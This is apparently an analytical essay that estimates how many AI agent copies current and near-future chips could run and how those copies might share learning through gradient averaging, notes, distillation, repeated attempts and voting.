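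An agent here is one session that runs without stopping. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40, so each agent works the hours of 4.2 employees, and the frontier range is equivalent to about 140 to 700 million full-time workers. This counts only hours, not speed or quality. As a rough check, an agent that writes 80 tokens a second produces 6.9 million tokens a day. At GPT-5's token use, that is the work of about one to nine people. The factor of 4.2 falls inside that range, but real agents would produce fewer tokens because they spend some of their time waiting for tools.

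In April 2025, Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Much of this forecast depends on the rapid progress in the *AI 2027* scenario, including large gains in algorithmic efficiency. At Dean's figure of 500 words a second, one copy would write 58 million tokens a day. A million copies would do the work of roughly 7 to 72 million people if they used as many tokens per task as GPT-5.

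| Estimate | What it counts | Hardware | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Workdays of eight hours, measured in tokens | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Brain method | Brains running day and night | The same chips | About 100,000 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | Sessions running at once | Chips from memory shipped 2025–2027 | 33–171 million |
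| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Sessions running at once | The same memory | 1.9 billion |
| Dean | Copies at 50 times human speed | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | 1 million |

Dean's million looks small beside Li and Bye's figures because each copy is very fast and the forecast covers a small part of one company's hardware. That part is 6% of the 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents he expected a leading company to have, or about a million, which is roughly twice what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI used for inference. Dean's forecast yields about three times as many workers on the same token counts. The two estimates agree fairly well, although Dean's copies are supposed to be much more capable and to run on more specialised chips.

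### How fast the numbers are growing

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with those sold by the same quarter a year earlier. Their combined capacity for serving agents had grown 4.6 times, but their peak arithmetic only 2.6 times. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* that the comparison assumes each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and each request adds about 1,000 new ones. Under that load, capacity depends heavily on the speed of memory and of the links between chips, and a GB300 can do eight times as much as the previous generation's H200.

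This is theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI checked the calculation against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicts. A constant shortfall would not change the growth rate, but growth will probably slow because Nvidia's next platform offers only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300 per chip, far less than the eightfold increase in the previous step.

Capacity figures of this kind hold the workload fixed, but developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese report on the study, the researchers tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, counting both the tokens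 it used and the price per token. A version of OpenAI's o3 from early 2025 reached a certain score on graduate-level science questions at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at 0.04 cents a question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimate. After two years, the same money would buy 25 times as many copies at the lowest of these rates and 169 times as many at Epoch AI's.

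Neither rate measures how many more copies a fixed stock of chips could run. Some of the fall in price comes from better hardware, which someone has to build, though this part seems modest. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 P100, or around 1.5-fold a year, although the gain for serving agents has recently been larger. Shrinking profit margins may explain another part. On average across the benchmarks, prices fell 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new and 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that the first company to reach a level charges extra until competitors catch up. Smaller margins let customers run more copies for the same money but don't add capacity. Multiplying 13 by 4.6 would therefore count the same gains twice.

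Developers may also train models specifically for the benchmarks, and few customers switch to the cheapest model every month, so savings on real work are probably smaller. A falling price for an old level of performance also doesn't mean that the best performance is getting cheaper. Training costs for leading models have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. This suggests that the first system as capable as a skilled professional could be expensive to run, but that within a year or two its owner could run many times more copies for the same money.

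### Memory for long texts

Every copy needs memory to keep its own text available. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache of Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes per token. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 TB of fast memory, and the model's weights take up 0.5 TB of it. Dividing the rest among copies gives the following maximum numbers of copies.

| Text held by each copy | Memory per copy | Copies that fit on one rack |
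|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 46,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 2,900 |
| 1 million tokens | 35 GB | 370 |

With short texts, chips reach the limit of their computing speed long before their memory is full. Long texts greatly reduce output whether computing speed or memory is the limit. After adjusting its model to real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, one-fortieth as many, with prompts of 128,000.

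Agents usually process long texts, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that this long-context work now dominates traffic on commercial inference systems. Estimates based on short prompts are therefore a poor guide to how many agents could work at once.

A full memory also slows every copy down, since the chips read all of it at each step. Reading 13.4 TB takes 23 milliseconds at the rack's nominal bandwidth and 78 at the 30% of that bandwidth that real systems achieve. With the fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, each copy runs about 12 steps a second, or perhaps 36 tokens if speculative decoding triples the rate. If the operator halves the number of copies, the remaining ones run almost twice as fast and total output falls by less than a tenth. Each further halving speeds up the remaining copies by a smaller factor and loses a larger share of total output, up to the extreme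 case in Dean's forecast.

Any count of agents therefore depends on how fast they have to run. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, counts the agents a system can support at set levels of writing speed and waiting time before the first token. Nvidia says its GB300 racks support up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at one of these levels. This figure is a manufacturer's best case and is measured per unit of electricity, so it doesn't contradict the eightfold gain per chip.

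### Chips and who gets them

Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Part of this growth comes from better chips and the rest from larger production. Production requires processors, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging, which joins the processors and memory closely enough to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of such memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor manufacturing. The industry can still take processor capacity away from phones and laptops, but other buyers have almost no memory or packaging capacity left to take, so growth has to wait for new production lines. Dean expected these two bottlenecks to limit the growth of chip production to about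 1.65-fold a year through 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Growth in computing capacity also depends on having data centres to house the finished chips.

No single developer has access to all the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind can't use all of Google's computing power either, because much of it goes to outside customers and other internal uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took over everyone else's share, their combined computing power would grow three- to fivefold, but they could do this only once. After that, Epoch AI argues, they could keep growing at the same pace only if the whole industry built faster, and it is already spending close to $1 trillion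 a year.

Within a company, copies compete with other work for computing power. Dean expected a leading developer in 2027 to use about 35% of its computing power for experiments and 20% for generating training data, with training runs and paying customers taking most of the rest. Only 5–10% would go to running AI researchers. A company could use more of its hardware to run copies, but if those copies do AI research, that would leave less hardware for the experiments they need.

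Epoch AI has raised the possibility of both a shortage and a glut of computing capacity. In May 2026 it estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and concluded that a shortage was likely, especially for agents working with long texts. In October, Li and Bye worried about a glut. If only a fifth of the new computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while AI companies' present growth would take their revenue to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The outcome depends mainly on how much work customers find for agents. If they find too little, the chips could run far more copies than anyone would pay for.

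## How copies can share what they learn

A copy keeps what it learns after training only in the text it has read and written. If one of a thousand agents finds out why a customer's database keeps failing, that information does not reach the other 999. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that digital systems can share such lessons in a way that people cannot. This is his main reason for calling them a better form of intelligence than ours.

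### Hinton's argument

An early version of this argument appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a summary of a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. He contrasts two ways of building a machine that learns. Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacture, but the same model can run identically on any number of them. An analogue machine could use far less power by exploiting the physical quirks of its components. What it learned would depend on those quirks, so its weights would be useless to another machine and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls such computation "mortal", and brains are mortal in this sense too. A younger machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, a process Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

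Some researchers think it is worth giving up easy copying to save energy. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) proposes a learning method that might suit analogue hardware. According to the paper, a program running on that hardware could not naturally be copied to millions of machines, but the energy savings would be substantial.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes thousands of copies of one model, each of which learns from its own data. The copies then average the changes to their weights, so each one benefits from what all the others learned. He estimated how much they can share in an episode of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab podcast *Machine Learning*. Copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange something like a trillion bits each time they share. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, and people talking exchange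 about ten bits a second. A trillion divided by a hundred is ten billion, so he concludes that these systems are billions of times better than us at sharing.

Hinton also expects sharing to matter more as agents start to act in the world. A single fast network can process a collection of pictures very quickly, but it can't speed up a supplier who takes an hour to reply. A thousand copies negotiating with a thousand suppliers can still collect a thousand hours of experience in one hour. Copying therefore helps where extra serial speed does not, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one result. If a thousand copies each follow a patient for six months, they will have no six-month results after one month.

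### One step of shared learning

The copies share gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction and relative size of the change that would increase the model's error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way.

1. All the copies hold the same weights, w.
2. Each copy takes n examples of its own and computes the average gradient over them. Call copy i's result gᵢ.
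3. The machines exchange these results and compute the overall average, ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N.
4. Every copy makes the same change to its weights, w ← w − ηḡ, where η sets the size of the step.

The copies started out identical and made identical changes, so they are still identical and can go round again.

Apart from rounding errors, the result is the same as a single model would get from one batch of nN examples, because averaging the averages of N equal-sized batches gives the average of all the examples. Engineers call this data parallelism, and OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) describes it as splitting large batches of data across many machines. It is the usual way to train a large model, so the sharing Hinton describes already happens on a huge scale, mostly before a model is released.

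Copies that share what they learn can gain more experience per hour than a single copy. A thousand copies can get through a thousand times as much text in a day as one. But they don't learn more from each example, so a model that needs a thousand examples to learn a skill still needs a thousand when each one goes to a different copy.

### What a trillion bits contain

Hinton's bit count measures how much data the copies exchange, which is a poor measure of the knowledge they share. Machines often use 16 bits to send each number in a gradient, which would raise the exchange from one trillion bits to 16 trillion, but the model would learn no more. The passage from Bostrom's book posted on AI Impacts mentions an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. If the bits sent were a measure of knowledge, one round of sharing would convey about a thousand times as much as a person knows.

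The examples a copy learns from set a much lower limit. All the copies already have the same weights, so the only information about the world that a gradient can give the others is what was in the data used to compute it. Suppose a copy reads 8,000 tokens, which is about 6,000 words, or 300 sentences of 20 words. At Hinton's figure of a hundred bits a sentence, its gradient can pass on at most 30,000 bits, even though sending it takes a trillion bits.

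Sending the gradient takes far more traffic than sending the text, but it saves the other copies the work of learning from the text. If a thousand people each read a different book, each knows one book, and learning the other 999 properly from one another would take almost as long as reading them. A thousand copies can each train on a different book and average their gradients, which gives every copy the effect of all thousand books.

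So the advantage over a lone learner, though still enormous, is closer to the number of copies than to ten billion. Hinton uses the smaller figure elsewhere, when he writes that sharing among thousands of agents is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

People also learn more from each sentence than models do in training. A driver who hears once that a bridge is closed takes another road. One small training step on the same sentence would barely change a model's predictions, and a fact often has to appear many times in the training data before a model can reliably recall it.

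### The critical batch size

The advantage of having many copies depends partly on how many can usefully share a single training step. Each gradient uses a few examples to estimate the direction that would help on all the data. With B independent examples, the random error is proportional to 1/√B, so a hundred times as many examples cut it to a tenth. Once the estimate is accurate, extra copies improve it very little. Taking a much bigger step doesn't solve this, because the gradient is reliable only near the current weights.

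*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) turned this reasoning into a formula that researchers still use. In the form given by *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance is

K = K_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

where K_min is the number of steps needed with unlimited batches and B_crit is the critical batch size. Multiplying by B gives the total number of examples, K_min × (B + B_crit), which can never fall below K_min × B_crit.

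| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of B_crit | 11 | 1.1 |
| One fifth of B_crit | 6 | 1.2 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |

The third row uses ten times as many copies as the first and finishes training 5.5 times as fast. Another tenfold increase in copies makes training less than twice as fast and uses 5.5 times as much data.

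Definitions of critical batch size vary, so published values are not always comparable. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) define it as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling. That is roughly a fifth of B_crit in the formula above. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. With the amount of data fixed, their fitted curve implies that a model 14 times as large has a critical batch size only about 26% larger. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size became about 3.5 times as large. The number of copies that can usefully learn in parallel therefore depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

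*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result in tokens as

B* = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the total number of training tokens. For a billion tokens this comes to about 390,000 tokens a batch, and for 152 billion, the most that the same work used, to 4.1 million. Ten times as much data raises the critical size about threefold. The number of steps that have to follow one another then rises 3.4-fold, so longer training takes longer even if the developer adds copies as fast as they remain efficient.

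More recent measurements show the same pattern but agree less closely on the values. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), runs of 10.4 billion tokens ended with almost the same error for every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, whereas the formula puts the critical size for such a run at 1.2 million. The useful size depends on the data, the training method and how carefully researchers tune it. It also changes during a run. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes experiments that branch off from a partly trained model to find the largest batch that does no harm. That size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with batches well beyond the limit ended up worse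 for the same number of tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) concludes that the largest batch a developer's hardware can handle may be a poor choice.

Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, and each copy contributes 8,000 tokens to a step. The formula gives a critical batch of 36 million tokens, which 4,500 copies would fill. The earlier example had 870,000 copies running on 1,000 racks, nearly 200 times as many. The formula is based on small models, and this estimate extrapolates it to about a hundred times more data than it was applied to, so 4,500 could easily be wrong by a large factor.

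The limit may also be higher for agents. The 2018 work on large batches reported limits ranging from tens of thousands of examples for recognising pictures to millions for playing the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI noted that more complex tasks tend to have noisier gradients. An agent that learns only whether a long task succeeded gets a very noisy signal. Averaging over many copies reduces that noise, but only up to a point. In the 2026 study of reinforcement learning (training by reward), a model wrote eight answers to each prompt. Over much of the range tested, the number of training steps needed fell almost in proportion to the increase in batch size, but batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts departed from that pattern.

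### Copies that drift apart

Averaging gradients works because every copy computes its gradient at the same weights. If the copies train separately for a while, each gradient is computed for a different network, and the average no longer matches what one model would learn from a larger batch.

Averaging the weights of two networks can destroy a skill they share. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × x. It doubles its input with weights (1, 2), and also with weights (−1, −2). The average of the two is (0, 0), which always gives an output of zero. Large networks have a vast number of arrangements of weights that behave identically. For instance, swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network does. Two models that start from different random weights will usually store the same skill in different places, so averaging their weights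 destroys it. Bostrom's condition is that minds need a standard format before they can swap memories. For neural networks, meeting it depends largely on whether they started from the same weights.

Developers can usually merge copies of a trained model by averaging their weights, provided further training hasn't changed those weights much. They sometimes train several versions of one model with different settings and merge them into a "model soup", which can perform better than any single version. Merging becomes riskier the longer the versions train separately and the more their tasks conflict.

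Engineers use this tolerance to train one model at several distant sites. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps before sending out the total change in its weights. The method combines these changes into one update to a shared model, and all the sites continue from there. In the original tests, on models of up to 400 million weights, training across eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

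The saving matters because links between distant data centres are slow. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes five seconds, a site that sends all its weights after each step spends 97% of its time waiting, while sending them once every 500 steps adds about 6% to the training time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in portions while training continues. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model of ten billion weights on machines across three continents. That model is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.6, but the result suggests that copies can learn together without being in one building or in constant contact.

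### Learning after release

Copies of a model in use don't share what they learn by default, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. However, developers keep some users' conversations and some records of agents' work where their terms allow it, filter them, and train a later version on them. All copies of that version then share what was learned, but the delay is typically weeks or months, rather than the hour Bostrom imagined.

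Models in narrow products can be updated faster. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It released a new version to users, recorded which suggestions they accepted, trained on the results and released again about two hours later. This is close to Hinton's picture of many copies with different experiences and one set of weights. It works partly because a programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds. When a copy advises on a lawsuit, the outcome may not be known for years, and even then it will be hard to tell how much the advice contributed.

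Forgetting is another obstacle. A network uses the same weights for many skills, and a gradient computed from new examples reflects only the error on those examples. If one task needs a certain weight to be near 1 and a new task needs it to be near 3, training on the new task alone will move the weight towards 3 and make performance on the old task worse. Developers limit the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by leaving most weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. Both methods help, but repeated updates still need a lot of checking.

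In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, that aims to build a system of a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a brain. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it will always need updating. That is a good reason to want continual learning, but the 20-watt system is still a goal, and the company's founders have an interest in sounding confident. Continual backprop, which resets a few little-used units at a time, also mainly helps a network stay able to learn new things, rather than keep what it already knows.

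Even if forgetting were solved, a developer might not want every copy to learn from every user. Safety tests apply only to the version tested, and a model updated every hour would change faster than testers could examine it. One customer's secrets could appear in another customer's answers, and someone who fed false lessons to a few copies could corrupt all of them. A developer who uses slower, filtered updates gives up some of the advantage Hinton describes in return for control over what the copies learn.

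### Sharing by text

Copies with fixed weights can still learn from each other by writing things down. The agent that diagnosed the faulty database can record the cause in a shared file, and any copy that reads the file can use the information at once. Text is easy for people to check and correct, and unlike averaging, it works between models from different companies. Agents also send each other messages during a task, but a file remains after the task ends.

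Software can share text much faster than Hinton's contrast suggests, because the figures of a hundred bits a sentence and ten bits a second describe people talking. At a hundred bits a sentence, the 72-chip rack's ideal reading rate of 8,000 tokens a millisecond comes to 30 million bits a second, or three million times the rate of human speech. Writing is slower. A copy that writes 80 tokens a second produces about three sentences, or 300 bits, each second. But a copy has to write a note only once for all the others to read it.

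Space is a tighter limit than speed. If 10,000 agents each leave a 1,000-token note every day, each day's notes total ten million tokens, about ten times what a leading model can hold at once. Copies then have to search the notes and choose what to read, and a lesson helps only if a copy that needs it finds it in time. Notes also take up memory in every copy that reads them, whereas a lesson in the weights takes up no extra room. Some skills are also hard to put into words. Written instructions for riding a bicycle are little use to someone who has never ridden one, and the same is probably true of much of what a model learns by practice.

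Distillation lies between the two channels. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton calls this kind of imitation slow and painful in analogue machines, but digital models can do it in more detail. If the teacher gives one next word a probability of 70%, a second 20% and a third 10%, the student can learn from all three numbers rather than only from the word the teacher picks. The two models can have different starting weights and even different designs. Distillation requires another round of training, and the student can pick up the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

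A developer can also distil notes into a model's weights by having the model answer questions with a useful note in its context, then training it to give the same answers without the note. Agents could collect lessons in files during the week, people or other models could remove the bad ones, and the next version could be trained on the rest. This seems a more likely near-term route to shared learning than constant averaging across a fleet, because there is a chance to catch errors at each stage.

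### Cultural learning

Knowledge that builds up in this way resembles a culture, and human history makes Ngo's emphasis on cultural learning among AIs plausible. People can do vastly more than their ancestors of 20,000 years ago with much the same brains, because each generation inherits what earlier ones worked out. A population of AIs might likewise improve with no change in innate ability if later copies started from what earlier ones had discovered.

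Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that intelligence is social, and that earlier leaps in it came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, so that the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They borrow the term "cultural ratchet" for knowledge that accumulates across generations without anyone having to reconstruct the whole, and they see language models, which learn from the written record of human exchange, as a continuation of it. Agents can already start new copies of themselves, give them different parts of a problem and recombine the results. They expect progress to come from societies of people and AIs,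 and think the idea of a single giant mind is almost certainly wrong.

The history is persuasive evidence about people but weaker evidence about copies. Knowledge accumulates only if somebody keeps the good ideas and discards the bad ones, and a million agents that start afresh with each task accumulate nothing. Evans and colleagues' experimental evidence is that reasoning models produce something like an internal debate, and that encouraging this makes their answers more accurate. That evidence concerns how one model works through a problem, not how copies pass lessons to each other over months.

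Their view is also in tension with Hinton's. They think conflict between perspectives is useful, but averaging gradients removes the differences between copies at every step. Copies that shared everything would learn quickly from wide experience, but none would reach a different conclusion from the rest. Human science relies on dissenters to notice when everyone else is wrong, and copies of one model already tend to make the same mistakes. An operator can keep some variety by having copies share what they learn as text, because they can read different notes without changing their weights.

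## What repeated attempts and votes by the same model add

The benefit of running a thousand copies of a model on the same problem depends mainly on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. If a program can check every answer, one success in a thousand attempts is enough, even if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Otherwise the operator has to choose by a vote, an average or a judge's opinion, and copies that share a misunderstanding can outvote the one that got it right.

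### Many attempts with a reliable checker

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a checker always recognises a correct answer. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 300 attempts, the chance of success is 95% if p is 1%, but only 0.03% if p is one in a million. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, or three million in the second case. The 870,000 copies in the earlier example could reach 95% in a single round if p is at least one in 290,000.

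A single attempt at a hard problem can have a tiny chance of success. If a proof needs twenty ideas in a row and a copy finds each of them half the time, it gets all twenty about once in a million attempts. But if a checker can confirm each idea before the copy moves on to the next, the copy needs two tries per idea on average, or about forty in all.

Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes a real case with seven conceptual steps. One of eleven attempts reached the right answer, about what we would expect if the model got each step right 71% of the time. At that rate, it would need 32 complete attempts for a 95% chance of success. If each step were checked before the next, it would need only about ten tries at single steps. One success is weak evidence for the exact rate, but the advantage of checking early doesn't depend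 on it.

Mathematics and programming suit this method best. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, comes with a program that checks every step mechanically. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 open problems written in Lean, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. An operator could run a million attempts at one of them without asking a mathematician to read the failures. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Software tests are less reliable, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an untested case.

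The formula also requires p to be the success rate on the individual problem. An average success rate of 1% could mean that a model has a 1% chance on every problem, or that it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. In the second case, extra attempts add nothing. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) re-analysed records of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, making 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competition maths problems. A single attempt succeeded 27% of the time on average. If that rate had applied to every problem, 15 attempts would have solved 99% of them. But 10,000 attempts solved only 98%, and some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, because the scoring covered only the final answer.

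Repetition also seems useless on some problems for stronger models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* extrapolated the results of repeated GPT-5 runs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. Going from 32 attempts to 64 would have added about half a percentage point to the share of problems solved, which seemed likely to level off below 50%. Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and it solved none. If p had been 1% on all ten, a thousand straight failures would have been almost impossible, though this doesn't prove that p was zero.

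### When checking is hard

Most professional work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can confirm that a legal strategy or a business plan is right. Operators often use another model as the checker, and it sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The proportion of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 1%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If p is one in a million and f is still 1%, only one accepted answer in 10,000 is right. Extra attempts don't help, because they produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions. A checker stays useful on harder problems only if its error rate falls roughly as fast as p. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites a more general result, that a checker's errors limit the gain from further attempts.

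Making more attempts at a problem can produce more right answers without making the final answer more accurate. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 attempts to 16 raised the share of geometry problems with at least one right answer among the attempts from 60% to 69%. The accuracy of the final answer, which a trained scorer helped to choose, stayed at 38%.

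Improving the checkers is therefore sometimes a better use of resources than running more copies. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines several imperfect checkers. This can work well if they make different mistakes, but if they all tend to accept the same kind of wrong answer, the combination will too.

### Voting at every step

Even without a checker, copies of a model can be highly reliable on long tasks made of easy steps. The mathematician John von Neumann showed decades ago that unreliable parts can make a reliable computer if the design includes spare parts and takes majority votes along the way (*Cognitive Cells*, 2026). Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

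Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making them all correctly. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with the current position and a written strategy. For every move, they collected answers until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system made all the moves without an error.

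Their formula explains why so few votes were enough. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, m the required lead and s the number of steps. Even if all wrong answers agree with each other, the chance of a perfect run is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ]⁻ˢ

To give a model a 95% chance of completing a million steps without an error, it is enough for the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes if single answers are wrong 0.1% of the time. The required lead rises to four votes at an error rate of 1% and eight at 10%. The number of votes per step grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

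Voting works only if each step is more often right than wrong and the errors rarely coincide. In two test runs on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both. But in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and their mistakes tended to coincide. The system therefore discarded overlong or badly formatted answers before counting votes.

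Meyerson and colleagues suggest that present models have nearly all the individual ability needed for very large projects, if somebody can break the projects into small enough steps. But breaking a project into such steps is much of the difficulty. In their experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and a short conventional program could have solved the whole puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that copies can reliably carry out a known procedure, but not that they can find one. Voting also doesn't reduce the number of moves that must be made in sequence, so at one second per move, a million moves would still take about twelve days.

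### Votes and averages

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. He considered voters who choose between two answers, make independent errors, and each have the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

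The reliability of a majority vote also depends on its margin. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time reach the right decision in 93.8% of cases, but when they split 8–6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

Copies of one model don't meet the independence condition. The usual correction starts with averages. If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of a smaller number of independent estimates would have the same variance, and that number is

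n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of independent estimates. It can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation of errors | 10 copies count as | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies count as about 3.3, and the last 900 add almost nothing.

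Bay and Yearick found that a single model's repeated attempts at one problem behave almost like independent tosses of a biased coin. This correlation arises because the bias differs between problems. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on seven out of every ten yes-or-no questions and 10% of the time on the other three. Its average accuracy is 66%. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large group of independent voters with that accuracy would almost certainly be right. But the majority of a thousand copies will almost always be right on the seven questions and wrong on the other three. The vote is therefore right 70% of the time, only four percentage points more often than a single copy.

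When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. Bay and Yearick studied another small model that tried 500 competition maths problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The right answer had a majority on only 20% of the problems, but it won the vote on 45% because the wrong answers were scattered. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. Nearly all of the improvement from voting came within about the first 64 attempts.

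Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found much smaller gains. They tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 copies. On school maths problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34% to 54%, but voting captured almost none of the improvement. One likely reason is that most of the models had to answer before explaining themselves, which left little room for their reasoning to differ. When copies could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one other copy in the group and by 26.6 points with 29 others. The chance to revise seems to have mattered much more than the number of copies.

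Averaging helped even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked the models for rough numerical estimates, of the kind the physicist Enrico Fermi was known for. If b is the bias that all copies share on a question and σ² is the variance between them, the mean squared error of n copies is

b² + σ²/n

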